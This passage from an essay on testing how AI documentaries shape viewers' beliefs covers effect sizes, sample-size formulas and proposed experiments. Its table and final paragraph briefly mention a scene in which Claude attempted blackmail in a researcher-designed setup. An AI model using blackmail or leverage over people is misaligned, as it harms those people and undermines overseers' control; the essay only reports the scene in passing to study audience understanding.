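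After about 50 days, the estimated effect had fallen from 0.14 to 0.115, or 82% of its earlier size, and was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't show that the effect had disappeared, because the drop was much smaller than the uncertainty around either estimate. The effect may have faded slowly, or too few people may have remained in the study to measure it well.

The result can't be applied directly to films about AI. Unlike YouTube viewers, participants received a $20 gift card and agreed in advance to watch to the end. The film was also about hostility between parties, which many Americans have felt for years. Opinions about AI are less settled, so a film might change them more, as the talk did among newcomers at Harvard. But those opinions might change back just as easily when the next news story appears.

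Climate films are a closer comparison, because they too warn of a disaster and ask viewers to act. Rachel Howell surveyed British audiences of *The Age of Stupid* before they saw it, just afterwards, and 10 to 14 weeks later. Their concern and motivation rose at first, but the increases didn't last. Like the people at the Harvard talk, these viewers were already much more concerned than the general public before seeing the film.

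Film may not have a special power over emotions, either. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video about international relations with written versions and found that the video didn't produce the strongest emotional reactions. This makes it a little more reasonable to apply findings about headlines to films. But an AI-generated clip is a poor stand-in for *AlphaGo*, where viewers spend 90 minutes getting to know real people.

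### Separating a film from the news

If polls found Americans more worried about AI in October 2026 than in March, *The AI Doc*, which opened in between, would be an unlikely explanation, because so much else happened in those months, including a series of AI-driven hacks. The film's known cinema audience was at most about 120,000, or roughly one American adult in 2,000, so a typical poll of 1,000 people would more likely than not include none of them. Even if the film had changed every cinema viewer's mind, a national poll couldn't detect it. The much larger streaming audience might show up in a poll, but nobody has published its size.

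It's also hard to establish who has seen a film. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, a report on a YouTube channel's videos about AI risk, found that people watched an average of 29% of one video and 35% of the other. If viewers of *The Thinking Game* did the same, they would have watched an average of 24 to 29 of its 84 minutes. Many would have seen the parts about games but missed most of the part about AlphaFold, the film's main subject. They could still truthfully tell a survey that they had watched the film on YouTube.

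Someone who saw all of *AlphaGo* and remembers Move 37 may have watched the film because they already loved Go. Asking people where they learned something is also unreliable, because they often remember a fact but forget its source.

### What a sound test would need

In a good experiment on *AlphaGo*, researchers would recruit people without first telling them the subject, then ask them about AI along with several unrelated topics. They would randomly assign participants to watch the film, watch an unrelated documentary of the same length, or read news reports from 2016 containing the same main facts. Comparing the film's viewers with those who watched the other documentary would show the film's total effect, and comparing them with those who read the reports would show what Kohs added to the news.

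The number of people needed depends on the size of the expected effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. For an effect of 0.14, as in the political trial, that is 800 per group, or 2,400 for three groups. The main comparison in that trial had only 584 people in two groups, so it had at best a roughly even chance of detecting an effect of that size. A small study that does find an effect will often overestimate it. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand would reduce the number needed, because researchers could then allow for people's starting views.

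To test memory, researchers should ask people to describe an event in their own words before asking about details. They could do this after a week, two months and a year. Questions about points on which the films mislead would be especially useful, because a wrong answer would be less likely to have come from accurate news reports.

| Film | Question | Mistake the film might cause |
|---|---|---|
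| *AlphaGo* | What did AlphaGo run on in Seoul? | A laptop |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | What could DeepMind's AI do to Google's servers in 2018? | Take control of all of them |
| *The Thinking Game* | When did China ban the broadcasts from Wuzhen? | During a game that Ke Jie was losing |
| *The AI Doc* | How did Claude come to attempt blackmail? | Spontaneously, in ordinary use |

Researchers should also ask how much people trust DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A film could leave viewers more afraid of AI and also more confident in the company developing it, and a survey that covered only fear would miss this. Answers about trust would be the most direct evidence of whether a film works as promotion.

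Paying people to watch shows what a film can do, but not what it does to those who would choose to watch it. To study that, researchers could offer free tickets to a random half of a large group and later question everyone. Suppose that 30% of those offered a ticket saw the film, compared with 5% of the rest, and that the two halves differed by 0.03 standard deviations in their views. Provided the offer itself didn't influence anyone, the effect on people who went because of the ticket would be

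0.03 / (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.12 standard deviations.

The weakness of this method is that it needs a huge sample, since most people ignore the offer.

The cheapest useful experiment would compare two versions of a single scene. Half the viewers could watch the blackmail passage from *The AI Doc* as released, and the rest could watch it with a caption explaining how researchers had set up the situation. Another pair of clips could show Lee's face with and without the orchestral score. Filmmakers already test different cuts. Kohs simplified *The Thinking Game* after test audiences couldn't follow the science. Someone could have called those same viewers a week later to ask what they remembered.
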